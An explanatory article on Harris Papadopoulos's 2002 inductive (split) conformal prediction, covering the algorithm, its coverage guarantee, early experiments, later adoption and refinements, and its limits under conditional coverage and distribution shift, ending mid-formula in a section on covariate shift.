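# Harris Papadopoulos's Inductive Conformal Prediction and Its Influence on Uncertainty Quantification and Machine Learning Safety

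## What did Papadopoulos and his co-authors propose in 2002?

In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Volodya Vovk and Alex Gammerman, then all in the computer science department of Royal Holloway, University of London, proposed a method they called the "inductive confidence machine". It replaces a trained model's single answer with a prediction set, a list of labels or an interval of values that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses beforehand. The method is also known as inductive conformal prediction, though most researchers now call it split conformal prediction.

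Papadopoulos was a doctoral student there, supervised by Gammerman and Vovk. In *Qualified Predictions for Large Data Sets*, the abstract of his 2004 thesis, Papadopoulos (2009) wrote that the slowness of an earlier method from the same group motivated the work. He moved to Cyprus the year he finished his doctorate. Frederick University's *Academic Personnel Short Profile / Short CV* lists him as an associate professor since March 2024. He leads the university's COIN Computational Intelligence Research Lab.

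### Bare predictions and a slow remedy

A model that predicts house prices might output $22,000 without indicating whether the true price could be $40,000. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues called such an output a "bare prediction". They found problems with two older theories that could show how reliable a prediction is. Bayesian methods give a probability for every possible answer, but the probabilities are reliable only if the modeller knows how the data arise, which rarely happens in practice. PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory assumes much less, but its bounds on the error rate are too loose to be useful except on unusually clean data.

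Gammerman and Vovk had been working on another approach since 1998, at first with Vladimir Vapnik. They called it the transductive confidence machine, but it is now known as full conformal prediction. To decide whether a candidate answer is plausible for a new case, the method adds the new case to the training data as if the candidate were true, refits the model, and measures how badly every example fits. If the new case fits worse than nearly all the others, the method rejects the candidate. It repeats all of these steps, including the refitting, for each candidate.

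Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* why the refitting matters. A model usually fits its training examples too well, so its errors on them are too small to compare with its error on a case it has never seen. Refitting with the new case in the training data treats every example the same way.

The full method requires a lot of computation. A classifier with six possible labels and 2,000 test cases must be trained 12,000 times. When the answer is continuous, there are infinitely many candidates, so the full method works only where an algebraic shortcut covers them all at once. Two decades after the first such shortcut was found, Papadopoulos's *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) listed only three regression techniques that had one: ridge regression, the lasso and nearest neighbours.

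### The algorithm

The 2002 proposal treats the examples alike with less computation. It compares the new case only with labelled examples that were also not used to train the model.

1. Split the labelled data into a proper training set and a calibration set of k examples.
2. Fit the model once, on the proper training set. Papadopoulos and his co-authors used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.
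3. Run the model on each calibration example and record a nonconformity score (they wrote "strangeness measure"), a number for how badly the true answer fits the prediction. Their first choice was the absolute error, |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the model's prediction.
4. For a new case, take a candidate answer y and score it the same way, by its distance from the prediction. Its p-value, p(y), is the share of the k + 1 scores (the k calibration scores and the candidate's own) that are at least as large as the candidate's.
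5. Keep every y whose p-value exceeds the error level α, the share of misses the user accepts. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The 2002 paper writes δ.

The score increases with distance from the prediction ŷ, so the remaining candidates form an interval centred on ŷ, which can be found without testing each candidate. The interval's half-width is the calibration error ranked α(k + 1) when the errors are sorted from largest to smallest.

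Suppose a hypothetical calibration set holds 99 houses and the user wants 95% confidence. Then α(k + 1) is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the half-width is the fifth largest of the 99 errors. If that error is $6,300, the interval for a house with a predicted price of $22,000 runs from $15,700 to $28,300. A price of $30,000 is $8,000 from the prediction. If only two calibration errors are at least that large, its p-value is 3/100, which is below 0.05, so the price is excluded. A price of $27,000 is only $5,000 away, and if eleven errors are at least that large, its p-value is 12/100 and it stays in the interval.

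The size of the calibration set limits the confidence level at which the interval is informative. With 99 calibration examples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/100, so at 99.5% confidence the method cannot exclude any value and the interval is the whole number line. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2011) uses calibration sizes that, like 99, are one less than a multiple of 100, so that error levels of 1% and 5% fall exactly on a rank.

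After running the model on the calibration set and sorting the errors, the method requires one prediction, one addition and one subtraction for each new case.

### Why the coverage holds

The claim is that coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, is at least 1 − α. The proof takes half a page in the 2002 paper and uses little more than counting.

The k calibration examples and the new case play no part in fitting the model. With the fitted model held fixed, if these k + 1 examples all come independently from one distribution, every order of them is equally likely, so the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank from largest to smallest. The interval misses the true value only when that error is among the α(k + 1) largest. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, those are five ranks out of a hundred, so the chance of a miss is 5%. Ties can only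 raise a p-value, so they make misses rarer.

This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution, which is why statisticians call the result distribution-free. It also holds whatever the quality of the model, but a bad model makes large errors on the calibration set, and these lead to wide intervals. In the extreme case, where the score gives every example the same value, every candidate has a p-value of 1. The prediction set is then the entire number line, which always contains the true value but is useless as a prediction.

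Papadopoulos and his co-authors assumed independent draws, but the proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the theorem for independent data and then note that exchangeability is enough. If the data are not exchangeable, for example because conditions change between calibration and use, the counting argument no longer applies.

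If no two scores tie, coverage also has an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(k + 1), which *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels* (2026) restates among the method's basic properties. With a 90% target and 99 calibration examples, true coverage therefore lies between 90% and 91%. The bound is a useful check on the original experiments.

### The Boston Housing test

The main test in 2002 used Boston Housing, a standard data set of house prices in 506 areas of the city. Prices range from $5,000 to $50,000, and each area has 13 attributes. The authors split the data 100 times into 382 examples for proper training, 99 for calibration and 25 for testing. They ran ridge regression with three kernels, which are functions that let a linear method fit curves. The figures below are for the polynomial kernel, with widths in thousands of dollars. The normalised score is a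 refinement that divides each error by a predicted error.

| Target coverage | Coverage, plain score | Median width, plain score | Median width, normalised score | Median width, full conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.6% | 9.6 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 12.6 | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.1 | 15.6 | 18.8 |

The coverage figures met or exceeded the targets, and Papadopoulos and his colleagues took this as confirmation of the theory. Under the theory, however, coverage at the first target should be at most 91%, and it was 93.6% with the polynomial kernel and 97.5% with the radial basis function kernel. If the splits were random, chance should move the average over the test's 2,500 predictions by only about 0.7 of a percentage point. Some feature of the implementation or the reporting probably made the intervals wider than the algorithm requires.

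The results for the third kernel, ANOVA splines, have a more obvious problem. Coverage with the plain score was 97.7% at the 90% target but 97.2% at the 95% target. A 95% interval contains the 90% interval for the same case, so on the same data it cannot miss the true value more often. Either one number is a misprint or the two come from different runs. The authors also wrote that success rates were at least equal to the desired level, but this kernel reached only 98.8% at the 99% target, a shortfall small enough to be chance.

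None of this affects the proof, and a later test on the same data produced the expected error rates. In their 2011 paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues again used 99 calibration examples, this time with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a weighted average of the labels of the most similar training examples. The intervals missed the true value 9.47%, 4.88% and 0.79% of the time, at targets of 10%, 5% and 1%.

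The full method uses every example both to fit the model and to judge the errors, so it should give narrower intervals than splitting the data. It did so at the two lower targets in the table, where the split intervals were about 27% wider than those of the better of two full methods. At 99%, however, the split intervals were 17% narrower. Papadopoulos and his co-authors called the difference small, which understates the gap at the two lower targets. The comparison is also imperfect, because the split intervals used the normalised score and the figures for the full methods seem to come from earlier publications.

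The 2011 experiments are a better guide because both methods used the same model, data and plain score. On Boston Housing, the median split interval was wider than the other method's by 13% at the 90% confidence level, 9% at 95% and 17% at 99%. On Abalone, where the model predicts the age of 4,177 shellfish, the gap was never more than about 3%. Setting aside data for calibration widens the intervals noticeably when there are 500 examples but hardly matters when there are thousands, and Papadopoulos and his co-authors intended the method for large data sets.

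### Intervals that widen where the model is weak

With absolute error as the score, every interval has the same width. The model may be very good on ordinary suburbs and hopeless on the waterfront, and both get ±6.3. The second score in the 2002 paper deals with this by dividing each error by an estimate of how large the error was likely to be:

score = |y − ŷ| / σ

Papadopoulos and his co-authors estimated σ by fitting a second ridge regression to predict the logarithm of the first model's error from the attributes of the case. They then took the exponential of that prediction, so σ is always positive. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, except that the threshold is now a ratio, and the half-width for a new case is that ratio times the case's σ. If the fifth largest ratio were 2.1 (again an invented figure), the half-width would be 4.2 for a house with a predicted error of 2 and 10.5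 for one with a predicted error of 5.

The proof still applies because σ depends only on the proper training set and the attributes of the case. If the error predictions are poor, the widths will be poorly chosen, but average coverage will still hold.

On Boston Housing, the gain was slight for the polynomial kernel. It was larger on Bank Rejection, a simulated set of 8,192 examples in which the model predicts the share of customers who leave because the queues are full. The median width of the 99% intervals there shrank from 0.51 to 0.40, on a scale of 0 to 0.7. On CPU Activity, which has 8,192 examples of the load on a university computer, it shrank only from 16.79 to 15.89, on a scale of 0 to 99. Papadopoulos and his co-authors reported widths for these two sets but not coverage.

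Normalisation showed a clearer benefit nine years later, when Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman tried six normalised scores for nearest-neighbour models. Some widen the interval when a case lies far from its neighbours, others when the neighbours' labels vary more, and two do both. The best score cut the median width of the 95% intervals on Boston Housing from 19.4 to 13.9. Only two of the six work with full conformal prediction, because the variation among neighbours' labels changes with every candidate label that the full method inserts into the data. The split method keeps the proper training set fixed, so it allows a much wider choice of scores.

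### From house prices to neural networks

Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman published a companion to the regression paper in 2002. *Qualified predictions for large data sets in the case of pattern recognition* dealt with classification and applied the method to nearest-neighbour classifiers. Vovk also introduced an on-line version that year in a paper of his own, according to his page *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*.

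Classification is in one way simpler than regression, because the candidates are a short list of labels and the method can compute a p-value for each. Papadopoulos set out the steps for neural networks in a 2008 book chapter, *Inductive Conformal Prediction*. A typical classification network gives one output per label and predicts the label with the highest output. Papadopoulos scored a label by taking the largest output among the other labels and subtracting the label's own output. If a network gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to three labels, the first scores −0.45, the second 0.45 and the third 0.65. A high score means the network gave some other label a much higher output.

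The user can fix an error level and receive every label whose p-value exceeds it, or take the single best label with two numbers, "confidence" and "credibility". Confidence is one minus the second largest p-value, and credibility is the largest p-value. Low credibility means that no label fits well, which suggests that the case does not resemble the training data. Papadopoulos admitted that the reasoning behind the confidence figure is informal, since the error level depends on the data instead of being fixed in advance.

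He tested the method on three benchmark data sets. In one of them, Satellite, the task is to identify the type of soil in satellite images from six possible labels, with 4,435 training examples and 2,000 test examples. He held back 199 of the training examples for calibration, which barely affected accuracy: the network was wrong on 10.40% of the test images, against 10.24% for one trained on all the training examples. At 99% confidence, the prediction sets missed the true label 1.11% of the time, and 39.28% of them contained several labels. That share is about what one would expect when a network that is wrong on a tenth of images has to produce sets that miss the true label only once in a hundred. At 95% confidence, 15.58% of the sets contained several labels and 4.67% missed the true label.

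On Shuttle, a set of 58,000 records of conditions in a space shuttle, the network was wrong on only 0.0414% of the test cases, and the method never gave more than one label. But at 90% confidence it gave no label at all for 10.92% of the cases, and these empty sets were its only errors. The threshold comes from the calibration scores, and with a network this accurate, roughly a tenth of correct predictions score worse than the threshold and so get no label. Coverage is therefore about 90%, even though the network is right 99.96% of the time.

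Papadopoulos estimated the running time of full conformal prediction because actually running it for comparison would have taken too long. On the Satellite dataset, the full method would train the network once for each of six labels and 2,000 test images, at 1,321 seconds each time, for a total of 183 days. The split method took 1,077 seconds, less than the plain network, because it trained on fewer examples. On the Shuttle dataset, with seven labels and 14,500 test cases, he estimated 53 years for the full method, while the split method took 11,418 seconds, a little over three hours.

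## How did inductive conformal prediction become the standard form?

For its first ten years, the method circulated mainly among the Royal Holloway researchers and people close to them. Statisticians at Carnegie Mellon University then took it from the group's 2005 book, renamed it and proved new results about it. Machine learning researchers adopted it under the new name when they wanted error bounds for neural networks.

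### The book and the symposium

The 2002 paper predates the term "conformal predictor". According to the history at the end of *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Glenn Shafer coined it on 1 December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. That book, published in 2005, was the first on the subject. Section 4.1 covers inductive conformal prediction, and much of the 2002 paper's later influence came through that section.

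In 2012 the field got its own meeting, the Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction and its Applications (COPA), which Papadopoulos and colleagues hosted in Greece. Some ideas appeared there before they became well known elsewhere. At COPA in 2020, Nicolo Colombo and Vovk proposed training a conformal predictor directly instead of applying the method to a finished model. A DeepMind team published a similar idea in 2022. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues describe the two efforts as independent in *Preface to 'Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction'*.

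### From the book to the statisticians

The method's route into statistics is well documented. In *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data*, Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2013) wanted prediction bands for whole curves, such as recordings of neurons firing. Full conformal prediction was too slow, so they used the "Inductive Conformal Predictor", with half the data for fitting and half for calibration. They credited the idea to section 4.1 of the 2005 book and did not cite the 2002 paper.

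They also found an advantage besides speed. Suppose the nonconformity score is the distance from a case to the nearest of several cluster centres. If the full method adds a very distant candidate to the data and recomputes the clusters, the candidate gets its own cluster, centred on itself. Its distance is then zero, so it appears to fit perfectly, and the prediction set is unbounded. The split method doesn't move the centres, so it excludes the candidate as long as there are more than 2/α examples (20 when α is 0.1). The 2005 book's solution is to leave each case out when computing its own score, but that takes far more computation.

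*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, by Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), did the most to spread the method. It appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2018. They wrote that the method "seems to have been overlooked" and named it split conformal prediction. They cited the 2002 paper but adapted their algorithm from the work on curves, which had come out in a journal in 2015. They also placed the 2002 paper in the "online prediction literature", which is not quite right, since its method trains once on a fixed data set. Their remark about neglect was fair for their own subject, regression with very many variables, but less fair for machine learning, where COPA was already four years old.

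### What the new paper added

One addition was the upper limit on coverage given earlier, which becomes 1 − α + 2/(n + 2) when n labelled examples are split evenly. This limit addresses the concern that the method might meet its target only by being far too cautious.

The limit applies to coverage and does not stop intervals from being wide. To study width, Lei and colleagues compared split intervals with two ideals:

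- An ideal interval around the fitted model, whose width comes from the exact distribution of the model's errors. The width of the split interval approaches this one as the data grow, provided the fitted model settles down to some fixed function, even a wrong one.
- The shortest possible interval, which requires knowing the true relationship between the attributes and the outcome. The split interval approaches this one too, if the model converges on that relationship.

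An imperfect model adds little width here, because the gap between the two ideal widths is at most proportional to the model's mean squared estimation error. The results assume that the noise has the same distribution for every case, so they do not cover the problem that the normalised score was meant to solve. The matching results for the full method also assume that changing one label barely changes the fitted model.

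Lei and colleagues then compared the two methods on simulated data, with a 90% coverage target, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The settings were a straight-line relationship with normal noise (A), a curved relationship with many extreme values (B), and a straight-line relationship with extreme values, correlated variables and noise that differs between cases (C).

| Data and model | Setting | Mean width, full | Mean width, split | Difference |
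|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, 10 variables, linear regression | A | 3.53 | 3.84 | +9% |
| | B | 6.59 | 7.38 | +12% |
| | C | 20.61 | 24.88 | +21% |
| 500 examples, 490 variables, ridge regression | A | 3.35 | 3.38 | +1% |
| | B | 5.95 | 5.89 | −1% |
| | C | 15.55 | 15.03 | −3% |

Coverage stayed between 89.5% and 91.5% throughout. In the ridge experiments, the full method took more than a thousand times as long as the split method. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) summarises the comparison by saying that the two methods often give very similar intervals, which is true of the ridge results. With 100 examples, the split intervals were noticeably wider, but widths in settings B and C varied so much between runs that only the 9% gap in setting A is clearly more than chance. This pattern agrees with the 2011 finding by Papadopoulos and his co-authors that splitting did more harm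 on small data sets than on large ones.

Splitting can also make a model impossible to fit. Ordinary linear regression needs at least as many examples as variables, so with 500 examples and 490 variables it can be fitted to the whole data set but not to half of it. Lei and colleagues had to leave the split method out of their comparison for that case.

Another drawback is that the split is random, so two people with the same data can get different intervals. Lei and colleagues considered making several splits and keeping only the values that every interval contains. Each interval must then have a stricter error level, and they proved that under fairly general conditions the resulting interval is wider than one from a single split, so they recommended splitting once.

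For simplicity, they held back half the data for calibration, and did not try to settle how much was best. Holding back more makes the threshold less erratic but leaves less data for training, which makes the model worse. *Design-based conformal prediction* still described the best ratio as unknown in 2023. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) works out how the split affects the expected length of the interval and the error in its coverage.

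The paper came with an R package, conformalInference, that reproduces all its experiments. Others have since extended the software with two packages, described in *conformalInference.multi and conformalInference.fd* (2022), for predicting several numbers at once or a whole curve.

Angelopoulos and Bates credit this group with introducing conformal prediction to thousands of researchers, including themselves. They also name Rina Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani, who went on to produce much of the recent theory. Vovk told them that he remembers Wasserman's involvement as a landmark in the field's history.

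### Why it suited neural networks

Nguyen and colleagues note that full conformal prediction is infeasible for deep networks because it requires constant retraining. The split method needs only one fit. It also works on a network that someone else has trained, since the user only needs to run the network on labelled cases it has not seen.

Another, less obvious reason is that the guarantee for the full method holds only if the training procedure treats all the examples alike, whatever their order. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) point out in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that the split method has no such restriction. Engineers can tune the network, stop training early or reorder the data, as long as they don't use the calibration set to do so.

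### A new score in the old procedure

Romano and colleagues showed how much a better score could improve the method. They started with quantile regression, which predicts a percentile of the outcome instead of its average. To learn the 95th percentile, training penalises a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Models of the 5th and 95th percentiles together give an interval that should contain 90% of outcomes and is wider where outcomes vary more. But this 90% coverage is not guaranteed when the estimates are imperfect.

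Conformalized quantile regression corrects the interval with a calibration set. If q_lo(x) and q_hi(x) are the two estimated percentiles for a case x, the score is

score = max{q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x)}

The score is positive when the true value y falls outside the interval, and equals the distance by which it misses. When y falls inside, the score is negative. The rest is the 2002 procedure. If Q is the calibration score ranked α(k + 1) from the top, the output is the interval

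[q_lo(x) − Q, q_hi(x) + Q]

Suppose the estimated percentiles for a house are $15,000 and $30,000. In thousands of dollars, a true price of $33,000 would score 3, and a true price of $20,000 would score −5. If Q is 1.2, the intervals were too narrow, and this one becomes $13,800 to $31,200. If Q is −2, they were too wide, and it becomes $17,000 to $28,000. The absolute error and the normalised score cannot correct a quantile model this way, because they build a symmetric interval around a single prediction.

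Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 data sets with a target coverage of 90%, randomly splitting each data set into training and test data 20 times. They divided the outcomes in each data set by their average size so that interval widths would be comparable across data sets.

| Method | Mean width, neural network | Mean width, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, absolute error | 2.16 | 2.24 |
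| Split conformal, normalised score | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| Quantile regression alone | 1.49 | 2.23 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 1.41 |

All the conformal methods covered about 90% of outcomes. Quantile regression alone covered 88.5% with the neural network and 92.6% with the random forest. The new intervals were about a third narrower than the plain ones and almost a quarter narrower than the normalised ones, and they beat both on 10 of the 11 data sets. Part of their advantage over quantile regression alone may come from tuning, because Romano and colleagues adjusted the percentiles for their own method but fixed them at 5% and 95% for the uncorrected models.

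They also explained why the normalised score did worse. Its error model learns from the first model's errors on the training data, but a large network can fit that data almost perfectly, leaving almost no error to learn from.

In this paper, Romano and colleagues cite five of Papadopoulos's works, use the 2002 paper for their ridge regression baseline and take their neural network baseline from a 2011 article he wrote with Haris Haralambous. They date the normalised score to his 2008 and 2011 papers, although it had already appeared in the 2002 one.

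Another way to combine the two techniques appeared the same year. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the version by Romano and colleagues typically gives narrower intervals than the alternative. Candès also co-authored the paper by Romano and colleagues, so the comparison is not independent.

### The tutorial and the textbook

By the time Angelopoulos and Bates wrote their tutorial, full conformal prediction had become a special topic, which they leave until section 6. They call the split form the most widely used version but give no figures. Their procedure for the split form has four steps: find a rough measure of uncertainty in a trained model's output, turn it into a score, compute a threshold on the calibration set, and keep every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

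The steps start from a model that is already trained, so the user only has to find some fresh labelled examples. The tutorial's opening example uses about 500 images to calibrate an image classifier. The score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and the calibration takes only a few lines of Python. Most of the other examples also come with code that readers can run, which probably helped adoption as much as any theorem did.

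Angelopoulos and Bates's textbook with Barber, for Cambridge University Press, also begins with the split method. It covers the full method two chapters later, then derives the split method as a special case. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tighten the upper limit on coverage by showing that, when no two scores tie, coverage is exactly (1 − α)(k + 1), rounded up to a whole number, divided by k + 1. With a 90% target, that is exactly 90% for 99 calibration examples and 90.1% for 100.

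### Software and uses outside research

MAPIE, an open-source Python library, implements conformal prediction and is compatible with scikit-learn, a popular machine learning toolkit. Angelopoulos and Bates report that the *Washington Post* used conformal prediction on the night of the 2020 US presidential election to estimate how many Democratic and Republican votes were uncounted.

In their introduction to a 2026 special issue of a Royal Society journal, Nguyen and colleagues add several industrial uses. The drug company AstraZeneca has used conformal prediction and a related technique, Venn prediction, to reduce the number of compounds it has to test in the laboratory. Microsoft's Azure cloud service uses conformal prediction to detect anomalies. Researchers have also tried it on automated weeding and breast cancer risk.

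Nguyen and colleagues do not specify which form of the method each item in the list uses, so the list is evidence for conformal prediction in general. With a large neural network as the underlying model, the split form or something close to it is the only practical choice. Research has also grown quickly. One review in the same issue covers 106 papers on conformal prediction for language models alone.

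### Who gets the credit

Researchers who write about the method's history agree that Papadopoulos and his co-authors were the first to propose it. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the 2002 paper with the first description of split conformal prediction and with both of its scores, the absolute error and the normalised version. *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021), which like the 2013 paper is about predicting curves, also credits Papadopoulos and his co-authors with the method.

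Credit is less consistent elsewhere. *Design-based conformal prediction* correctly attributes the name "split" to the 2018 paper and the name "inductive" to the 2002 one. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, mention only the 2018 paper when they list work on the two scores, although Barber also co-wrote the textbook that traces both to 2002. In their preface, Nguyen and colleagues explain inductive conformal prediction without citing the 2002 paper. They cite the 2005 book instead, as Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman had done, and call later work by Lei and Wasserman pioneering in conformal regression. The omission can hardly reflect a dispute over priority, since Gammerman and Vovk co-wrote both the preface and the 2002 paper.

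The counting argument goes back at least to the early 1940s, when the statistician Samuel Wilks used the ranks of past measurements to set limits that would contain a known share of future ones. Statisticians call these limits tolerance regions, and the 2002 paper linked its work to them. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the early literature on them as mathematically very close to conformal prediction. Papadopoulos and his co-authors contributed a way to apply such ranks to the errors of any trained model, so that the guarantee no longer depended on understanding the model. The Carnegie Mellon group made this method much more widely known, though it did not discover the method independently.

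### Papadopoulos's later research

Papadopoulos has continued to work on conformal prediction, in both the split form and others. Gaussian process regression produces its own prediction intervals, but these can be badly wrong when the modeller's assumptions do not fit the data. In a 2023 paper, he combined it with conformal prediction so that coverage holds even then. He has also worked on multi-label prediction, where one item can have several correct labels, as when a news story is about both politics and health. The number of candidates makes this difficult, since 20 possible labels can be combined in more than a million ways. His review of the subject, in the same Royal Society issue, compares the available methods by their guarantees, how they handle labels that tend to occur together, how well they cope with large numbers of labels, and the form of their output.

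## What does the coverage guarantee leave out, and when does it fail?

The guarantee applies only to coverage averaged over all cases and all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. Coverage can still be poor for some kinds of cases or with an unlucky calibration set, and the guarantee doesn't limit the size of the prediction sets. It also depends on exchangeability, which often fails once a model is in use.

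### Coverage is an average over cases

Suppose 90% of the houses in a city are ordinary and 10% are on the waterfront. If the intervals contain the true price for 98% of ordinary houses but only 18% of waterfront houses, average coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. The intervals meet the user's 90% target for this average, called marginal coverage, even though they are usually wrong for waterfront houses. Conditional coverage would require 90% for each kind of house separately and, in its strictest form, for every combination of attributes.

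*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor who uses intervals with 95% marginal coverage to tell each patient how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage overall, as long as coverage for older patients was sufficiently above 95%.

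No method can guarantee full conditional coverage for every distribution and still be useful. Vovk (2012) proved this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* by adapting a lemma of Lei and Wasserman. The result applies to continuous features, where no exact combination of values has a positive probability of recurring. At almost every point, a regression method with conditional coverage of 1 − α must output a prediction set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. A classifier must include each label with probability at least 1 − α, so with ten labels and 90% coverage, its sets contain at least nine labels on average.

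The proof compares two cities whose training data would almost always look the same. Suppose a method gives bounded price intervals for houses with certain attributes in the first city. Some range of those attributes is so narrow that the training data will almost certainly contain no house in it. The second city is identical, except that the prices of houses in that range are spread evenly over an enormous interval. The method would therefore almost always give the same bounded intervals in both cities, and in the second they would nearly always miss the true price. A method that must work in every possible city can avoid this only by giving infinite intervals.

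Conditional coverage is possible with assumptions about the distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, point out that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has conditional coverage when the relationship is linear and the noise is normal with constant variance. They show that without such assumptions, a method with conditional coverage produces prediction sets that are, on average, no smaller than those from a method that randomly returns every possible answer with probability 1 − α and no answers otherwise.

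A weaker requirement is coverage for every group that makes up at least some share δ of the population. Barber and colleagues describe a simple way to meet it: run an ordinary method at the stricter error level αδ. To get 95% coverage for every group that includes at least a tenth of patients, the doctor would use 99.5% intervals. Even if all the misses fell on one tenth of patients, that tenth would still have 95% coverage. These intervals are very wide, but the paper's main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better. The requirement is this demanding because it applies to every possible group, including arbitrary collections of patients with nothing in common.

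### Calibrating by group

The problem is manageable if the user defines the groups beforehand. Vovk sorts the calibration examples into categories and computes each candidate's p-value using only the examples in its own category, so the counting argument applies within each category. Categories can depend on the label as well as the features. For example, a spam filter can calibrate separately on spam and legitimate email, with a stricter error level for legitimate email because losing a real message does more harm than letting spam through.

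Guaranteeing coverage within each category takes more data, because each category needs at least 9 calibration examples at 90% confidence and 99 at 99%. If the user wants coverage by age, sex and diagnosis together, the number of categories multiplies and many will have too few examples.

In *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), Gibbs, Cherian and Candès replace the single threshold with one that varies with the features. The user chooses a class of functions, and the method computes a new threshold for each test case. Coverage then holds when the cases are reweighted by any function in the class. If the class includes a function that equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, coverage holds for that group, and the groups can overlap.

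Choosing the class is difficult. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tests this method on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, and iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera images. The researchers found it hard to define a class that matched the changes in these images, so they used a general-purpose one. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group coverage to groups defined by features and labels together. Its bound on the coverage error grows with the number of groups and is loosest for rare groups, which are often the ones users worry about most.

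### The luck of the calibration draw

A user normally calibrates once, and the resulting coverage depends on which examples are in the calibration set. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the tenth largest score. If the scores are continuous, true coverage across possible calibration sets follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. The standard deviation falls to just under 1 point with 999 examples and rises to 6.5 points with 19, which might be all that a small category has.

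Vovk shows how to allow for this by choosing a stricter error level. Suppose a user with 99 calibration examples wants at least 90% coverage from at least 95% of calibration sets. Taking the fifth largest score as the threshold, which amounts to asking for 95% coverage, leaves a 2.5% chance of falling short. The sixth largest would leave a 6.1% chance, which is too high. For larger calibration sets there is a simpler but cruder rule. To keep the chance of a shortfall below δ with k calibration examples, replace α with

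α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2k)

With 999 examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives an error level of about 0.061. Unlike coverage by group, this protection does not require changing the method itself.

### Valid sets can be useless

Vovk distinguishes validity, meaning that coverage reaches its target, from efficiency, meaning that the prediction sets are small. Split conformal prediction guarantees only validity. Suppose a classifier has ten possible labels and a nonconformity score unrelated to the true label. At a 90% target, each label has about a 90% chance of staying in the set, so the sets contain nine of the ten labels on average. Measured coverage would still be about 90%, so the user also has to check the size of the sets.

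Other methods with the same guarantee also need a good score. Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof of the known result that any method guaranteeing coverage for all exchangeable data is a conformal predictor with some score. They also show that the score giving the smallest sets on average is one divided by the probability density of the answer given the features. Nobody knows this density in practice, so the size of the sets depends on how well the model approximates it.

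Even this ideal score can lead to poor conditional coverage. Its prediction sets include only the answers whose density exceeds a common threshold. When a case is hard to predict, its probability is spread thinly over many answers, so more of it falls below the threshold. The sets that are smallest on average can therefore have their lowest coverage on the hardest cases.

### When the data change

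Average coverage depends on the mix of cases. If waterfront houses in the earlier example grow from a tenth of cases to half, coverage drops from 90% to 58%, even though the model predicts each kind of house as well as before. Coverage also falls if the model's errors grow. If the calibration scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a 90% target gives a threshold near 9. If the scores on new cases are then spread evenly from 0 to 20, only 9/20 fall below the threshold, so coverage is about 45%. If the new scores are instead between 0 and 5, every interval contains the true answer but is wider than necessary.

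Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measured the loss of coverage on two real data sets with a 90% target. They used full conformal prediction with linear regression, but the split method also assumes exchangeable data. One set records electricity prices, demand and transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Coverage on this set was 85.2%, with the shortfall concentrated in the middle of the period, when transfers were harder to predict. After the researchers shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%.

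The other test predicted the change in Democratic votes in US counties between 2016 and 2020. Barber and colleagues trained on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested on 1,957 counties elsewhere, to imitate an election night when eastern results arrive first. Coverage was only 74.3%. They designed this split to break exchangeability, so the figure does not estimate the coverage a newsroom would get on a real election night.

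### Reweighting the calibration set

One correction applies when the features change but their relationship to the answer does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new cases. The weight w(x) is the density of x among the new cases divided by its density in the calibration data. Each calibration score then counts for a share of

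w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₖ) + w(x))

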